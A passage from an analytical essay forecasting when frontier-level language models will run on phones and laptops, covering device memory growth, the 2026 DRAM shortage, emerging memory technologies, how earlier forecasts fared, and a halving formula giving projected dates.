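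| Phone | About 3 to 9 billion parameters | 18–24 months |

The low end of each range comes from popular public tests in which models had plenty of time to reason. The high end is a better guide for people who need quick answers or use models for unusual work. Where a laptop falls in its range also depends on how much memory it has.

The top two rows are surprisingly close, given that the desktop costs over $22,000. GLM-5.2 scored one point higher than Qwen3.8 27B on the summer index. The larger model can probably recall many more facts, but an average score mostly hides that difference.

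The ranges for the larger machines give the lag on the day a new model comes out. The lag then grows by a month every month until someone releases a better model that fits. By early December 2026, GPT-5.5 was more than seven months old, and Qwen3.8 27B was still among the leading models of its size.

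## Will phones and laptops get the memory they need?

Phones lag further behind the frontier than laptops mainly because they have less memory, and device makers have added memory slowly. The table compares 2020 with 2026, using this formula:

**doubling time = years elapsed ÷ log₂(new amount ÷ old amount)**

| Device | Measure | 2020 | 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone Pro | Memory | 6 GB | 12 GB | 6.0 years |
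| Average new phone | Memory | 5 GB | 8.4 GB | 6.7 years |
| Cheapest MacBook Pro | Memory | 8 GB | 16 GB | 6.0 years |
| Largest MacBook Pro | Memory | 64 GB | 128 GB | 6.0 years |
| Top GeForce gaming card | Memory | 24 GB | 32 GB | 14.5 years |
| iPhone Pro | Bandwidth | 34 GB/s | 115 GB/s | 3.4 years |
| Cheapest MacBook Pro | Bandwidth | 68 GB/s | 153 GB/s | 5.1 years |
| Top GeForce gaming card | Bandwidth | 936 GB/s | 1,792 GB/s | 6.4 years |

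The 2020 average for phones comes from Counterpoint Research's *Smartphones Beat DRAM Drum to Meet Performance Demand* (2021). The later average is for December 2025, so the phone row covers only five years.

Because manufacturers add memory in steps, the result depends on the starting year. Counting from 2019, when the iPhone Pro had 4 GB, gives a doubling time of 4.4 years. Growth used to be much faster, with iPhone memory doubling every 20 months from 128 MB in the first iPhone in 2007 to 1 GB in the iPhone 5 in 2012. Some Android flagships have stopped gaining memory. Samsung sold the Galaxy S20 Ultra with 12 or 16 GB in 2020 and sells the S26 Ultra with the same amounts now.

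One cause is that DRAM, the type of chip used for working memory, stores each bit as a charge in a tiny capacitor that is hard to shrink further. Chipmakers once doubled the number of bits per area about every 18 months, but in the past decade they have doubled it only about once.

Phones also had little use for more memory until language models arrived. In 2021 Counterpoint Research thought 4 GB was enough for an ordinary phone and pointed out that more memory drains more power even when partly empty. The average iPhone sold in December 2025 had almost 10 GB, 2.2 GB more than a year earlier. Counterpoint attributes this increase, a record for Apple, to preparation for running large models on the phone.

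The memory limit on gaming cards is partly commercial. NVIDIA's RTX PRO 6000, a professional card, uses the same processor design as the RTX 5090 but has 96 GB of memory and costs several times as much.

### Why memory became scarce in 2026

Samsung, SK hynix and Micron make most of the world's DRAM, and they sell it to data centres as well as to phone and laptop makers. The high-bandwidth memory in AI chips competes with ordinary memory for the same production capacity (TrendForce, 2025). Micron told investors in 2024 that a gigabyte of high-bandwidth memory takes about three times as much silicon as a gigabyte of ordinary DDR5.

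Data centres also need huge amounts of ordinary memory, including the low-power kind found in phones. One NVIDIA Vera server processor can use 1.5 TB of this low-power memory, as much as 125 flagship phones contain.

Technology companies spent so heavily on data centres that they outbid phone and laptop makers for memory. In the first quarter of 2026, the contract price of ordinary DRAM, which chipmakers negotiate with large buyers, rose 90 to 95 percent, according to TrendForce's *Memory Price Outlook for 1Q26 Sharply Upgraded* (2026). For the second quarter, TrendForce's *Mobile DRAM Contract Prices Continue Rising in 2Q26, Pressuring Smartphone Production* (2026) estimated a further rise of 78 to 83 percent for LPDDR5X, the memory in recent high-end phones.

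In February, Gartner (2026) predicted that memory and solid-state drives together would cost 130 percent more by the end of the year. By August, device makers were already paying over 300 percent more than a year before, according to IDC (2026).

Rising memory prices affect cheap phones most, because memory makes up so much of their cost. According to research by the firm Omdia, cited in *Thanks, AI companies* (Rao, 2026), RAM and storage together rose from 32 percent of the cost of parts for phones under $400 in the third quarter of 2025 to 59 percent in the first quarter of 2026. If the other parts cost the same as before, the price of memory roughly tripled in those six months. Omdia's *Global smartphones priced below $400 will decline by 22%* gives a share of over 64 percent for phones under $99.

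At these shares, doubling both the RAM and the storage of a phone under $400 would have added 32 percent to its parts bill in 2025, and 59 percent a few months later. Premium phones have more room in their budgets for an upgrade, but memory and storage also passed 30 percent of their parts cost by July, according to Cyprus Mail's *Global smartphone shipments fall as memory crisis reshapes market* (2026).

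### How long the shortage may last

IDC's December 2026 forecast is bleak. The table combines figures from Gangwar's *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more* (2026) and TechSpot's *PC shipments are headed for their lowest level since 2005* (2026). The 2025 figure for PCs and the phone prices before 2027 are calculated from the percentage changes.

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
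| Smartphones shipped | 1.27 billion | 1.09 billion | 953 million |
| Smartphones under $200 | 533 million | 285 million | 180 million |
| PCs shipped | 296 million | 255 million | 227 million |
| Average smartphone price | $455 | $585 | $682 |

IDC estimates that AI customers have already secured about half of the available memory capacity. It doesn't expect the shortage to ease until the second half of 2028, and even then the new factories will probably serve AI and server customers first.

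TrendForce is slightly more optimistic. In late November, it forecast that contract prices will rise more slowly through 2027, possibly level off in the second half, and start falling in the first quarter of 2028, according to すまほん!!'s *メモリ価格高騰、2027年後半以降終了か？* (2026, in Japanese). If AI companies cut back sooner, prices could start falling in the last quarter of 2027. Four months earlier, TrendForce had expected prices to keep rising throughout 2027. It revised its forecast partly because some Chinese cloud companies had begun buying less server memory, although North American ones quickly made up the difference.

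The two forecasts are compatible, because prices can start to fall well before memory is cheap. Prices have to fall 75 percent to undo a fourfold increase. If they fall 10 percent per quarter from early 2028, that would take until 2031. At 20 percent per quarter, about the pace of the worst quarters of the 2022–23 slump, it would take until the middle of 2029.

Le Xuan Chiew, a research manager at Omdia, thought in July that memory prices were unlikely to return to their pre-2025 levels. Some industry sources expect the shortage to last until 2029 or 2030, according to Gangwar. But memory shortages have often ended in gluts, because new factories take years to build and tend to open at the same time. TrendForce expects strong growth in supply from 2026 to 2028, so a sharp fall in AI spending could quickly make memory cheap.

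### Have new devices lost memory?

The average phone has gained some. TrendForce projects an average of 8.5 GB for 2026, up 10 percent from the year before. (Its figures aren't directly comparable with Counterpoint's.)

But the average can rise without any phone getting more memory. Suppose a company sells equal numbers of phones with 4 GB and 12 GB, for an average of 8 GB. If it then sells a third fewer of the 4 GB phones, the average rises to 8.8 GB, also a 10 percent increase. Something like this is probably happening now, since manufacturers are phasing out phones with 2 or 3 GB and making fewer cheap phones in general.

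Within each price class, memory has mostly stayed the same or shrunk. TrendForce reports that 12 GB is becoming the norm in high-end phones while fewer have 16 GB, that mid-range phones are returning to 8 GB, and that entry-level phones are settling at about 4 GB. Counterpoint Research found that most flagship ranges were keeping their 2025 memory, with large increases only in the most expensive models. In December 2025, IDC (2025) expected Pro phones to stay at 12 GB, and Apple's new ones did.

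The evidence on laptops is weaker because it consists largely of forecasts. Early in the shortage, TrendForce predicted that mid-range laptops would shift from 16 GB towards 8 GB and that high-end ones would centre on 16 GB, according to Club386's *8GB laptops may become the new norm, due to RAM shortage*. Counterpoint Research found that by the second quarter of 2026, PC makers were raising prices, cutting back entry-level configurations or favouring premium models, but it didn't break these changes down by memory size. Laptops with 16 GB haven't disappeared, and Gangwar mentions holiday deals on some for under $500.

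Laptop buyers have been getting less for their money. EMSNow's *Rising Memory and CPU Prices Could Push Mainstream Notebook Prices Up* gives TrendForce's estimate that the price of a $900 laptop could rise nearly 40 percent, to about $1,250, if manufacturers and shops keep their usual margins. At the top of the market, Apple charged $9,499 for its first Mac Studio with 512 GB of memory in 2025. The current version, which also has a newer processor, starts at $22,299.

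So a buyer with enough money can get as much memory as before the shortage, but someone with a fixed budget gets less. IDC (2026) warned in February that a phone at a given price might drop from 12 GB to 8 GB. If the operating system and other apps need 4 GB, that one-third cut would halve the memory left for a language model, from 8 GB to 4 GB.

### What new technology could add

Several kinds of hardware could help, but most of them speed memory up without making it larger.

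| Technology | Status | Expected gain | More room for parameters? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop chips with large shared memory | On sale | Up to 128 GB for one model | Yes |
| LPDDR6 memory | Standard published in 2025 | 1.3 to 1.8 times the bandwidth | Only if makers fit more |
| UFS 5.0 phone storage | Announced in 2025 | About twice the reading speed | Indirectly |
| Stacked memory for phones | Samsung plan for 2028 | Over 200 GB/s | Not by itself |
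| Computing inside memory | Research and prototypes | Perhaps twice the speed | No |

Of the options here, only laptops with a large shared memory already let buyers run much bigger models. Apple has sold laptops with 128 GB since 2023. AMD followed in January 2025 with the Ryzen AI Max+ 395, a chip for Windows laptops and small desktops. It also supports 128 GB, but reads that memory at 256 GB/s, less than half the speed of Apple's M5 Max. Price limits these machines more than engineering does, so they should benefit most when memory gets cheaper.

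LPDDR6 is the successor to the memory in today's phones and thin laptops. JEDEC, the industry body that sets memory standards, published its specification in July 2025. Each channel carries 24 bits at a time instead of 16, and eight-ninths of those bits are data. At 10.7 to 14.4 billion transfers per second, a phone with four channels gets:

**4 channels × 24 bits ÷ 8 × 8/9 × 10.7 to 14.4 billion = 114 to 154 GB/s**

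The fastest common LPDDR5X memory has a bandwidth of 85 GB/s. Xiaomi's new O3 chip is listed at 113.8 GB/s, which matches LPDDR6 at its lowest speed, so the first phones with LPDDR6 may already be here. If a 4 GB model fits in a phone's memory, it could run at up to 38 tokens per second on the fastest LPDDR6, compared with 21 on LPDDR5X.

Faster storage may do more to increase model size, because the programs described earlier keep experts in storage. In October 2025 JEDEC announced UFS 5.0, the next storage standard for Android phones, with speeds of up to 10.8 GB/s. Current UFS 4 phones read a little over 4 GB/s. Edge0's phone model needs about 7 GB of experts per second to reach its advertised speed, which UFS 5.0 could in principle supply from storage alone. The 397-billion-parameter Qwen model needs 1.6 GB of experts per token in Woods's version, so its ceiling would be about 7 tokens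 per second, compared with the 0.6 an iPhone reached. Real speeds would be lower, since drives read scattered blocks more slowly and a phone would soon get hot and slow down.

Storage also looks likely to get cheaper before DRAM does. According to すまほん!!, TrendForce expects flash chips to be oversupplied and their contract prices to fall in 2027, while DRAM stays scarce. Phones have kept gaining storage even during the shortage. TrendForce's *Tight Supply of Low-Capacity NAND Flash and AI Upgrades* (2026) projected that average storage per phone would grow 4.8 percent in 2026, partly because chipmakers are discontinuing their smallest flash chips. For the next two years, developers who want larger models on phones therefore have a good reason to work on streaming them from storage.

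Stacked memory for phones would be a cheaper version of the high-bandwidth memory used in data centres. Samsung said in February 2025 that it planned the first mobile products for 2028, with bandwidth above 200 GB/s and energy use of 1.9 picojoules per bit. At 200 GB/s, the memory would draw about 3 watts, which a phone could sustain much more easily than the 12 watts implied by Ma and Patterson's figures for ordinary phone memory. Samsung's figures are targets, however, and its energy figure may not count the same components as Ma and Patterson's. Korean newspapers reported in 2025 that Apple was considering similar memory for a 2027 iPhone, but Apple has not confirmed this.

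Computing inside memory puts small arithmetic units on the memory chips, so less data has to travel to the processor. Samsung reported in 2021 that, in simulations, a phone version more than doubled speed and cut energy use by over 60 percent on tasks such as translation. Five years later, phones still don't normally include it. Phone makers would need processors and software designed for it, and the arithmetic units take up chip area that could hold more memory.

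### Why most devices trail the newest ones by years

Most people's phones have less memory than a new flagship. The average new phone has only slightly more memory than the iPhone Pro had in 2023. People keep their phones for several years, so the average phone in use has less memory than the average new one.

The shortage lengthens this delay. Assuming roughly 4.5 billion smartphones are in use, replacing them all would take three and a half years at the 2025 rate of shipments and about four years and nine months at the rate IDC forecasts for 2027. Shipments in the third quarter of 2026 were already 20 percent lower than a year earlier, and the lowest for that quarter since 2013, according to Semiconductor Today's *Smartphone shipments shrink 20% in Q3/2026 as memory crisis reshapes competition*.

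In a white paper hosted by Micron, Counterpoint Research estimated that phones able to run generative AI made up just over 20 percent of shipments in 2024, and projected about 45 percent in 2027 and nearly two-thirds by 2030. If those shares rise steadily between the dates and people keep each phone for four years, about a third of phones in use could run generative AI at the end of 2027 and just over half at the end of 2030. The projection could easily be too high, because it predates the shortage and Micron sells memory.

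However, the fall in sales is concentrated among phones that could barely run a language model. In IDC's forecast, sales of phones under $200 fall by about 350 million units from 2025 to 2027, which is more than the fall in the whole market. Sales of phones above $200 therefore rise by about 5 percent, although some of those are phones that used to cost less than $200. The number of capable phones will probably keep growing. People with little money will wait longest for one, because they will keep old phones or buy new ones with 4 GB of memory.

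### Three doubling times for memory

A model can use only the memory left over after the operating system and other apps. On iPhones, this usable memory has grown about as fast as total memory. An app can use about half of the 12 GB in a current Pro, and developers measured roughly the same share on iPhones from 2017 to 2019. If system software stopped taking up more memory, usable memory would grow faster than total memory. For example, a phone that reserves 6 GB would double its usable memory by going from 12 GB to 18 GB.

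The table assumes that usable memory keeps pace with the total and starts from today's flagship phone and high-memory laptop.

| Case | Doubling time | Phone, 2030 | Phone, 2035 | Laptop, 2030 | Laptop, 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 4 years | 24 GB | 57 GB | 256 GB | 609 GB |
| Middle | 6 years | 19 GB | 34 GB | 203 GB | 362 GB |
| Slow | 10 years | 16 GB | 22 GB | 169 GB | 239 GB |

The fast rate is close to the iPhone's average since 2012. It would require prices to fall steeply from 2028 and phone makers to compete on how large a model their phones can run, as Apple seemed to start doing in 2025.

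The middle rate matches memory growth in the iPhone Pro and both MacBook Pro rows since 2020, and is slightly faster than the average phone's. It already includes some recovery, because with little growth before 2028, manufacturers would have to add memory faster than usual afterwards to catch up with that rate.

At the slow rate, memory grows only about as fast as chipmakers have lately increased the number of bits per unit area. This is plausible if data centres keep outbidding other buyers into the 2030s, and it would even be an improvement for gaming cards.

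Even the fast rate of memory growth is much slower than the rate at which models shrink. If the model size needed for a given ability halves every six months, six months of model development does as much to fit that ability on a device as four years of memory growth. Memory growth matters more for running models of a fixed size and for storing facts, which hardly compress.

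## How have earlier forecasts turned out?

In a post titled *Deep learning coming to phones*, a user of OpenAI's developer forum guessed that it would take 20 to 30 years before phones "could run something like GPT-3". The user thought it might take less time with a breakthrough in new materials or in photonic processors, which calculate with light. Even counting from GPT-3's release in 2020, the guess meant 2040 at the earliest. In April 2024, Microsoft ran Phi-3-mini, which scored far higher than GPT-3 on the MMLU exam, on an iPhone.

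"Something like GPT-3" most naturally means a model with similar abilities, and the user considered only better hardware as a way to get one. The guess looks much better if it meant a model of GPT-3's size. GPT-3's parameters take up 87.5 GB at 4 bits each, so a phone would need about 95 GB of memory to fit them alongside the operating system and other apps. If phone memory keeps doubling every six years, flagship phones will have that much around 2044.

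### Would large models cost too much to run?

In 2021, people who expected AI to transform the economy argued about whether it would be too expensive to use. OpenAI charged 6 cents for 750 words from GPT-3. The pessimists reasoned that a model with 1,000 times as many parameters would cost $60 for the same text, about as much as a good human writer. The optimists replied that developers could distil large models into small ones, and that building an expensive model first was the most reliable way to get one that was cheap to use.

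The pessimists had some evidence from Google's Switch Transformer, an early mixture-of-experts model. When Google distilled it into much smaller dense models, those models kept only about a third of its advantage over ordinary models of their size.

The optimists were right about distillation, as DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter distilled version of R1 shows. They were also right about prices, since OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna is far better than GPT-3 and costs a sixtieth as much per input token.

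The pessimists were right that running costs would shape the models companies build. Nobody has released a dense model anywhere near 1,000 times GPT-3's size. Kimi K3 has 16 times as many parameters as GPT-3 but uses fewer per token. The pessimists' biggest mistake was doubting that mixture-of-experts designs would make inference much cheaper.

### What "GPT-3 class" meant in March 2023

In December 2022, Rickard (2022) wrote in *Local AI* that running models locally was "still unfeasible on most end-user devices". Rickard guessed that GPT-3 needed about 300 GB of memory, while an iPhone had about 6 GB. But Rickard argued that memory size was the wrong way to look at the problem, because better software, specialised chips and smaller models could quickly change what was feasible.

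They did so within ten weeks. In February 2023, Meta offered LLaMA's parameters to researchers who accepted its terms, and within days someone posted an unofficial download link. On 10 March, the developer Georgi Gerganov released llama.cpp, a program for running LLaMA on a MacBook at 4 bits per parameter. The 7-billion-parameter version took up 4 GB and the 13-billion-parameter version just under 8 GB.

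Willison (2023), in *Large language models are having their Stable Diffusion moment*, describes the next few days:

- Willison ran the smaller model on a laptop that night and the larger one the next morning.
- On 12 March, Artem Andreenko ran the smaller model on a Raspberry Pi with 4 GB of memory. It took about 10 seconds per token.
- On 13 March, Anish Thite ran LLaMA on a Pixel 6 phone, at 26 seconds per token.

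At that speed, the phone would have needed almost two hours to write a 256-token reply. The model was about as large as the Raspberry Pi's memory, so the Pi probably had to keep reloading parameters from storage.

Willison called the 13-billion-parameter model "GPT-3 class" because Meta had reported that it beat GPT-3 on most tests. But Meta had tested the uncompressed model, and Willison ran it compressed to 4 bits per parameter. It was also a base model, which had not been trained to follow instructions. Stanford researchers released a version with that training, called Alpaca, on the day of the phone demonstration.

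"GPT-3 class" referred to benchmark performance. Willison wrote that GPT-3 itself would still need several data-centre chips costing over $8,000 each. Even so, he had expected to wait a few more years for a model this good to run on a personal computer.

### SemiAnalysis' argument from memory bandwidth

Two months later, Patel and Wisdom (2023) published a much more careful forecast, *On Device AI*, in the newsletter SemiAnalysis. They argued that models as large as GPT-4 or the full-size PaLM "could never hope to run on laptops and smartphones", even with five more years of hardware improvements. Those five years end in May 2028, but most of the reasoning can already be checked.

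They calculated the largest practical model in four steps:

1. An average person reads about 250 words per minute, so a model should write at least 8.33 tokens per second.
2. The processor needs every parameter for every token. It can't keep them on the chip, because on-chip memory holds only about 0.6 GB in an area the size of an iPhone processor.
3. Storage is too slow. The fastest PC drives read 6 GB/s at best, and most phones and PCs read less than 1 GB/s. The parameters therefore have to be in RAM.
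4. Other apps and the model's working data use half of the memory bandwidth.

Together these give:

**largest model = bandwidth ÷ 2 ÷ (8.33 × bytes per parameter)**

An iPhone 14 reads memory at about 34 GB/s, which limits it to models of about 1 billion parameters at 16 bits or 4 billion at 4 bits. Patel and Wisdom also gave a limit of 3 to 4 billion for Apple's M2 chip and Intel's best desktop processors. That limit seems to assume 16 bits, since the M2 reads memory at 100 GB/s and the same formula allows 12 billion parameters at 4 bits.

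The phone limit was a good forecast. In 2024 Apple began including a model with about 3 billion parameters on its phones. In Microsoft's test, Phi-3-mini, which has 3.8 billion parameters, generated over 12 tokens per second on an iPhone, while the formula gives about 9.

The table compares the main assumptions with what has happened since.

| Assumption in 2023 | Outcome by late 2026 |
|---|---|
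| Better chips will provide enough arithmetic | Right: arithmetic units are mostly idle while a model writes |
| 8.33 tokens per second is the minimum | Too strict for chat, too lenient for models that reason at length |
| Half the bandwidth is available | Too strict: good software uses 70 to 80 percent |
| The processor reads every parameter for every token | Right for dense models, wrong for mixture-of-experts models |
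| Parameters have to be in RAM | Right for most dense models, wrong for mixture-of-experts models |
| Data centres are cheaper because users share each read | Right |

The reading speed of 8.33 tokens per second is based on two tokens per word, but English averages about 1.3. At that ratio, about 5.6 tokens per second would keep up with a reader. But a model that writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning before it answers would take 20 minutes to start answering, even at 8.33 tokens per second.

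The conclusion still holds for the dense PaLM. At 4 bits, PaLM takes up 270 GB, so by this formula a laptop would need 4,500 GB/s of bandwidth. The best MacBook Pro has 614 GB/s. Even a laptop that could use all its bandwidth for the model would need almost four times as much as the MacBook Pro has.

The result is different for sparse models. By the same formula, the MacBook can handle 74 billion active parameters at 4 bits. Qwen3.5-397B uses 17 billion and Kimi K2.5 uses 32 billion, so bandwidth doesn't rule out either model. GPT-4 was reportedly a mixture-of-experts model too, but with about 280 billion active parameters it would still be too slow. Patel and Wisdom were probably right about the two models they named and wrong about later models of similar size.

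In March 2026, Daniel Woods and others got around the problem of fitting the whole model into memory by streaming experts from storage. In June, a post collected by Backlist (2026) estimated that a MacBook with 64 GB of memory should run DeepSeek's Flash model this way at about 14 tokens per second, and that one with 128 GB should run DeepSeek's Pro model at about 4 tokens per second.

Whether the forecast has already failed depends on what counts as running a model. Less than three years into its five-year period, people had run a trillion-parameter model on a laptop chip at 1.7 tokens per second and a 397-billion-parameter model on a phone at 0.6. Both speeds were far below what Patel and Wisdom required.

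### The same laptop, 20 months later

The SemiAnalysis article would have badly misled anyone who read it as a forecast of models' ability. In *I can now run a GPT-4 class model on my laptop*, Willison (2024) describes running Meta's Llama 3.3, a dense model with 70 billion parameters, in December 2024. It used 40 GB of memory and generated 8.7 tokens per second, slightly above Patel and Wisdom's minimum.

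Willison had bought the laptop in January 2023, before their article came out, so this required no hardware progress. However, the laptop had 64 GB of memory, much more than most.

On LiveBench, a test designed to keep its questions out of training data, the uncompressed Llama 3.3 scored 49.8, the same as the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo. The 4-bit version on the laptop was probably a little worse. The first attempt to run the model on the laptop used up all its memory and crashed the machine.

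Some later comparisons don't have this uncertainty about compression. Hugging Face points out that OpenAI released gpt-oss-120B in a 4-bit format, so a laptop runs the same weights that testers score in data centres.

Patel and Wisdom did notice this trend, and counted small models that perform as well as last-generation large ones among the most important recent developments in AI. Their limit applied to model size, and gave little indication of how good a 4-billion-parameter model could become.

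### Forecasts with deadlines

In July 2023, Emad Mostaque, who then ran the image-generation company Stability AI, predicted that people would have "ChatGPT on your mobile phone without internet" by the end of 2024 (Business Today, 2023). OpenAI released no such app, but Mostaque was roughly right about exam-style ability. By then, phones could run Phi-3-mini, a language model that nearly matched the first ChatGPT on the exam-style benchmark MMLU, though not on general knowledge.

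Forecasting sites also have questions with deadlines, though few of them specify a personal device. For Metaculus' *Will a large language model (LLM) that is at least as capable* (2023), 107 people forecast whether a model as good as the original GPT-4 would be available for download before 2025. The answer was yes, as it was for Metaculus' *Will there be an open-source LLM with the capabilities of GPT 4*, which had a deadline two years later. The final forecasts were 99 percent for both, but people could update them as new models came out, so those figures are weak evidence of how well anyone predicted the result in advance.

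On Manifold, people bet play money on questions that other users write. One user asked whether they would manage to run DeepSeek-V3 entirely on their own graphics cards by 5 January 2025, about ten days after its release. Accrue's *Manifold Creator* lists a final probability of 1 percent, so the attempt apparently failed. The model has 671 billion parameters, which take up about 336 GB at 4 bits each, more than the combined memory of ten of today's best gaming cards.

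Manifold traders predicted the size of small models fairly well. In *Size of smallest open-source LLM marching GPT 3.5's performance in 2025?*, they expected a model of 1.83 GB to reach either 70 percent on MMLU or 35 percent on GPQA Diamond. Alibaba's 4-billion-parameter Qwen3, which takes up about 2 GB at 4 bits per weight, passed the MMLU mark in April 2025. A smaller model may have passed the GPQA mark.

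Forecasters may have been slightly too cautious in Manifold's *What year will an o3-mini level model first run on a phone?*. They gave 2026 a 68 percent chance and 2025 only 13 percent. To count, a model must run at 2 or more tokens per second and have scores comparable on most benchmarks to those of o3-mini, a small reasoning model that OpenAI released in January 2025.

Before the end of 2025, Nexa AI showed OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b running on an Android phone with 16 GB of memory. Willison reports in *Video of GPT-OSS 20B running on a phone* that OpenAI had described the model's results as similar to o3-mini's. The question's author was reluctant to count the demonstration without benchmarks of Nexa's compressed version. Like Patel and Wisdom's limit, this example depends on the number of active parameters. The model has about 21 billion parameters but uses only 3.6 billion per token.

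Other questions were too vague to be useful. Manifold's *Will an iPhone ship with a >1B LLM by 2025?* stood at 50 percent with six traders, even after Apple had described its 3-billion-parameter phone model. At that time, traders gave Apple a 15 percent chance of releasing a MacBook with a built-in language model by the end of 2025. That Manifold question, *Will Apple release a MacBook with LLM integration built in*, resolved yes because Apple's writing tools work offline. Traders had spent much of the discussion arguing about what "built in" meant.

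A harder test, Manifold's *Is scale unnecessary for intelligence*, is still open. Traders gave a 72 percent chance that before 2030 a model with under 10 billion parameters would score over 75 percent on GPQA (science), 95 percent on MATH and 80 percent on SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software), taking at most a minute per question. Different phone models have already reached the GPQA and MATH scores, but they took longer than the market allows.

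### Where the reasoning went wrong

Calculations about hardware held up well when the model stayed the same. Most errors came from assuming the model would not change, while developers were changing its design and training faster than phones improved. Forecasters who assumed this nearly always underestimated what a device could do.

Forecasters who had seen progress outpace their expectations could still underestimate it. In 2023, Willison had just seen a GPT-3-class model run on a laptop years earlier than expected, yet he still wrongly assumed that anything as useful as GPT-4 would need many times that laptop's resources.

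Size remains a much better guide to factual knowledge than to general performance. Artificial Analysis (2026) found in April that two models with 27 and 31 billion parameters matched versions of GPT-5 on its general index. On its knowledge test, which deducts points for wrong answers, they scored −42 and −45, while GPT-5 scored −10 at its medium setting. A prediction in 2023 that models on laptops would never hold as many facts as the best data-centre models would have been right so far.

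These examples are a small and probably biased sample, because people tend to remember and repeat forecasts that failed badly.

### Forecasts of adoption

Forecasts of how many people would use local AI have tended to be too optimistic or too vague to score. In The Batch (2023), the AI researcher Andrew Ng predicted "significant growth" in AI applications on PCs and phones but gave no number or date.

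When Microsoft launched its Copilot+ laptops in May 2024, it estimated that people would buy over 50 million AI PCs in the next 12 months (Microsoft, *Introducing Copilot PCs*, 2024). The term usually means any computer with a processor designed for AI. Gartner (2025) estimated that such machines made up 15.6 percent of the PC market in 2024 and projected sales of 77.8 million, or 31 percent of the market, for 2025. Those figures work out to roughly 50 million sales over Microsoft's 12 months, so its estimate was probably about right.

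The Copilot+ laptops sold poorly. Engadget's *Microsoft's Copilot+ AI PC plan fizzled, but it still served a purpose* cites IDC data showing they made up 1.9 percent of all PCs sold in the first quarter of 2025, which is probably under 1.5 million machines.

AI PCs in general kept gaining market share, reaching 42.5 percent of shipments in the third quarter of 2025, according to Omdia. But Kieren Jessop, an analyst at Omdia, says manufacturers' product plans drove this growth more than demand for AI did. People who needed a new computer got an AI processor with it. The AI features they used most, including Microsoft's new voice assistant, still ran mainly in data centres.

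## When will today's frontier models run on a laptop, and on a phone?

Several people have forecast when ordinary hardware will run a model as good as Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026. They all mean a future, smaller model. Anthropic hasn't released Fable 5's parameters, and Fable 5 itself is probably far too large for any laptop.

### Published forecasts

Pateder, in *Mythos-class models will diffuse throughout the world by 2029*, expects a model that runs on a laptop with 16 GB of memory to reach Fable 5's level by early 2029. The forecast extends the trend in Artificial Analysis' index for models that fit on a laptop, and gives a separate date for each amount of memory that a budget of $1,000 to $5,000 buys. Pateder assumes that laptops won't improve, which makes the dates cautious. But the dates are for matching benchmark scores. Pateder adds 6 to 12 months for real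 work, which moves the 16 GB date to between mid-2029 and early 2030.

Osman (2026), in *The Desktop Frontier*, chose an easier target and a better machine. In a mid-2026 talk, he predicted that a single RTX 5090 gaming card with 32 GB would run a model as good as GLM-5.2 within about 18 months, or by late 2027. GLM-5.2 has about 750 billion parameters, which occupy 375 GB at 4 bits each. Shrinking that to 24 GB, which leaves room on the card for the KV cache, takes four halvings. Osman cites the densing law's rate of one halving every 3.5 months, at which four would take 14 months. He calls his forecast conservative.

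By one measure it has nearly come true already, since Qwen3.8 27B fits on that card and scored within a point of GLM-5.2 on Artificial Analysis' index.

Osman also recalls a prediction from December 2025 that a 96 GB graphics card would run a model as good as Claude Opus 4.5, and says this happened by March. Epoch AI's capabilities index doesn't support that date, because Opus 4.5 scores 150 and no open-weight model of any size on the list had reached that score by the end of March. DeepSeek's updated V4 Flash scored 154 at the end of July. Hugging Face reports that a heavily compressed version of the original V4 Flash takes up 80.8 GB. If the update is the same size, the prediction came true about four months later than Osman thought.

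The blogger solresol adds up delays instead. Abilities take 4 to 8 months to spread from frontier models to open-weight ones, another 10 to 20 months to reach gaming cards, and about a year more to reach office computers. On this schedule, gaming cards would run the equivalent of Mythos, an Anthropic model known for its hacking ability, in 2028 or 2029, and office computers would run the equivalent of Fable 5 in autumn 2029. solresol admits to being terrible at forecasting and usually too conservative. The delay for gaming cards does look too long, since it puts them 14 to 28 months behind the frontier, while Epoch AI measured a lag of 6 to 12 months in August 2025.

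Extrapolating benchmark scores can also overestimate progress. Hugging Face found that the best score on a 128 GB MacBook Pro rose from 10 to 47 in two years, doubling every 10.7 months, and projected a score of about 75 by May 2027. Continued doubling at that rate would instead give 102, on an index made up largely of percentages, which cannot exceed 100.

### A formula for the date

A more transparent method is to count how many times a model has to halve in size before it fits:

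**years needed = log₂(memory needed ÷ memory available) ÷ (halvings of model size per year + doublings of memory per year)**

The top line is the number of times the model's size must halve for it to fit in the device's memory. Developers reduce that number by shrinking models, and device makers by adding memory.

Take a model with a trillion parameters. At 4 bits each, they need 500 GB. A phone with 8 GB free has 1/62.5 of that, which is about 6 halvings. A laptop with 24 GB free is about 4.4 halvings away. If memory stays flat, the formula gives:

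| Model size halves every | Phone, 8 GB free | Laptop, 24 GB free |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 months | 1.7 years | 1.3 years |
| 6 months | 3.0 years | 2.2 years |
| 12 months | 6.0 years | 4.4 years |

Including memory growth changes these dates little. If model size halves every six months and memory doubles every six years, the ratio of model size to memory halves about 2.17 times a year, and smaller models account for 2 of those halvings. Framework (2026), a computer maker with an interest in the claim, similarly says that new, smaller models have made its 32 GB and 64 GB desktops more capable, which partly makes up for the price increases caused by the memory shortage.

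### Dates for Fable 5

To use the formula for Fable 5, we need its parameter count, which Anthropic doesn't disclose. The nearest thing to evidence is the estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was 9.7 trillion parameters in Li's original analysis and about 1.5 trillion after corrections. The table therefore uses 1.5 and 10 trillion.

Uncertainty about a model's size has only a limited effect on the date. Doubling the assumed size adds one halving, which delays the date by 3.5 to 12 months.

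The three cases combine the halving times for model size (3.5, 6 and 12 months) with the doubling times for memory (4, 6 and 10 years). The projections start in June 2026. A flagship phone has about 6 GB free for an app, slightly less than in the example above. The table assumes that a laptop has 24 GB free out of 32 GB, or 100 GB out of 128 GB.

| Device | Fable 5's assumed size | Fast | Middle | Slow |
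|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop, 128 GB | 1.5 trillion | March 2027 | October 2027 | Early 2029 |
| | 10 trillion | December 2027 | Early 2029 | Mid-2031 |
| Laptop, 32 GB | 1.5 trillion | October 2027 | September 2028 | Late 2030 |
| | 10 trillion | Mid-2028 | End of 2029 | Mid-2033 |
| Phone, 12 GB | 1.5 trillion | Spring 2028 | Autumn 2029 | Late 2032 |
| | 10 trillion | Early 2029 | Late 2030 | Spring 2035 |

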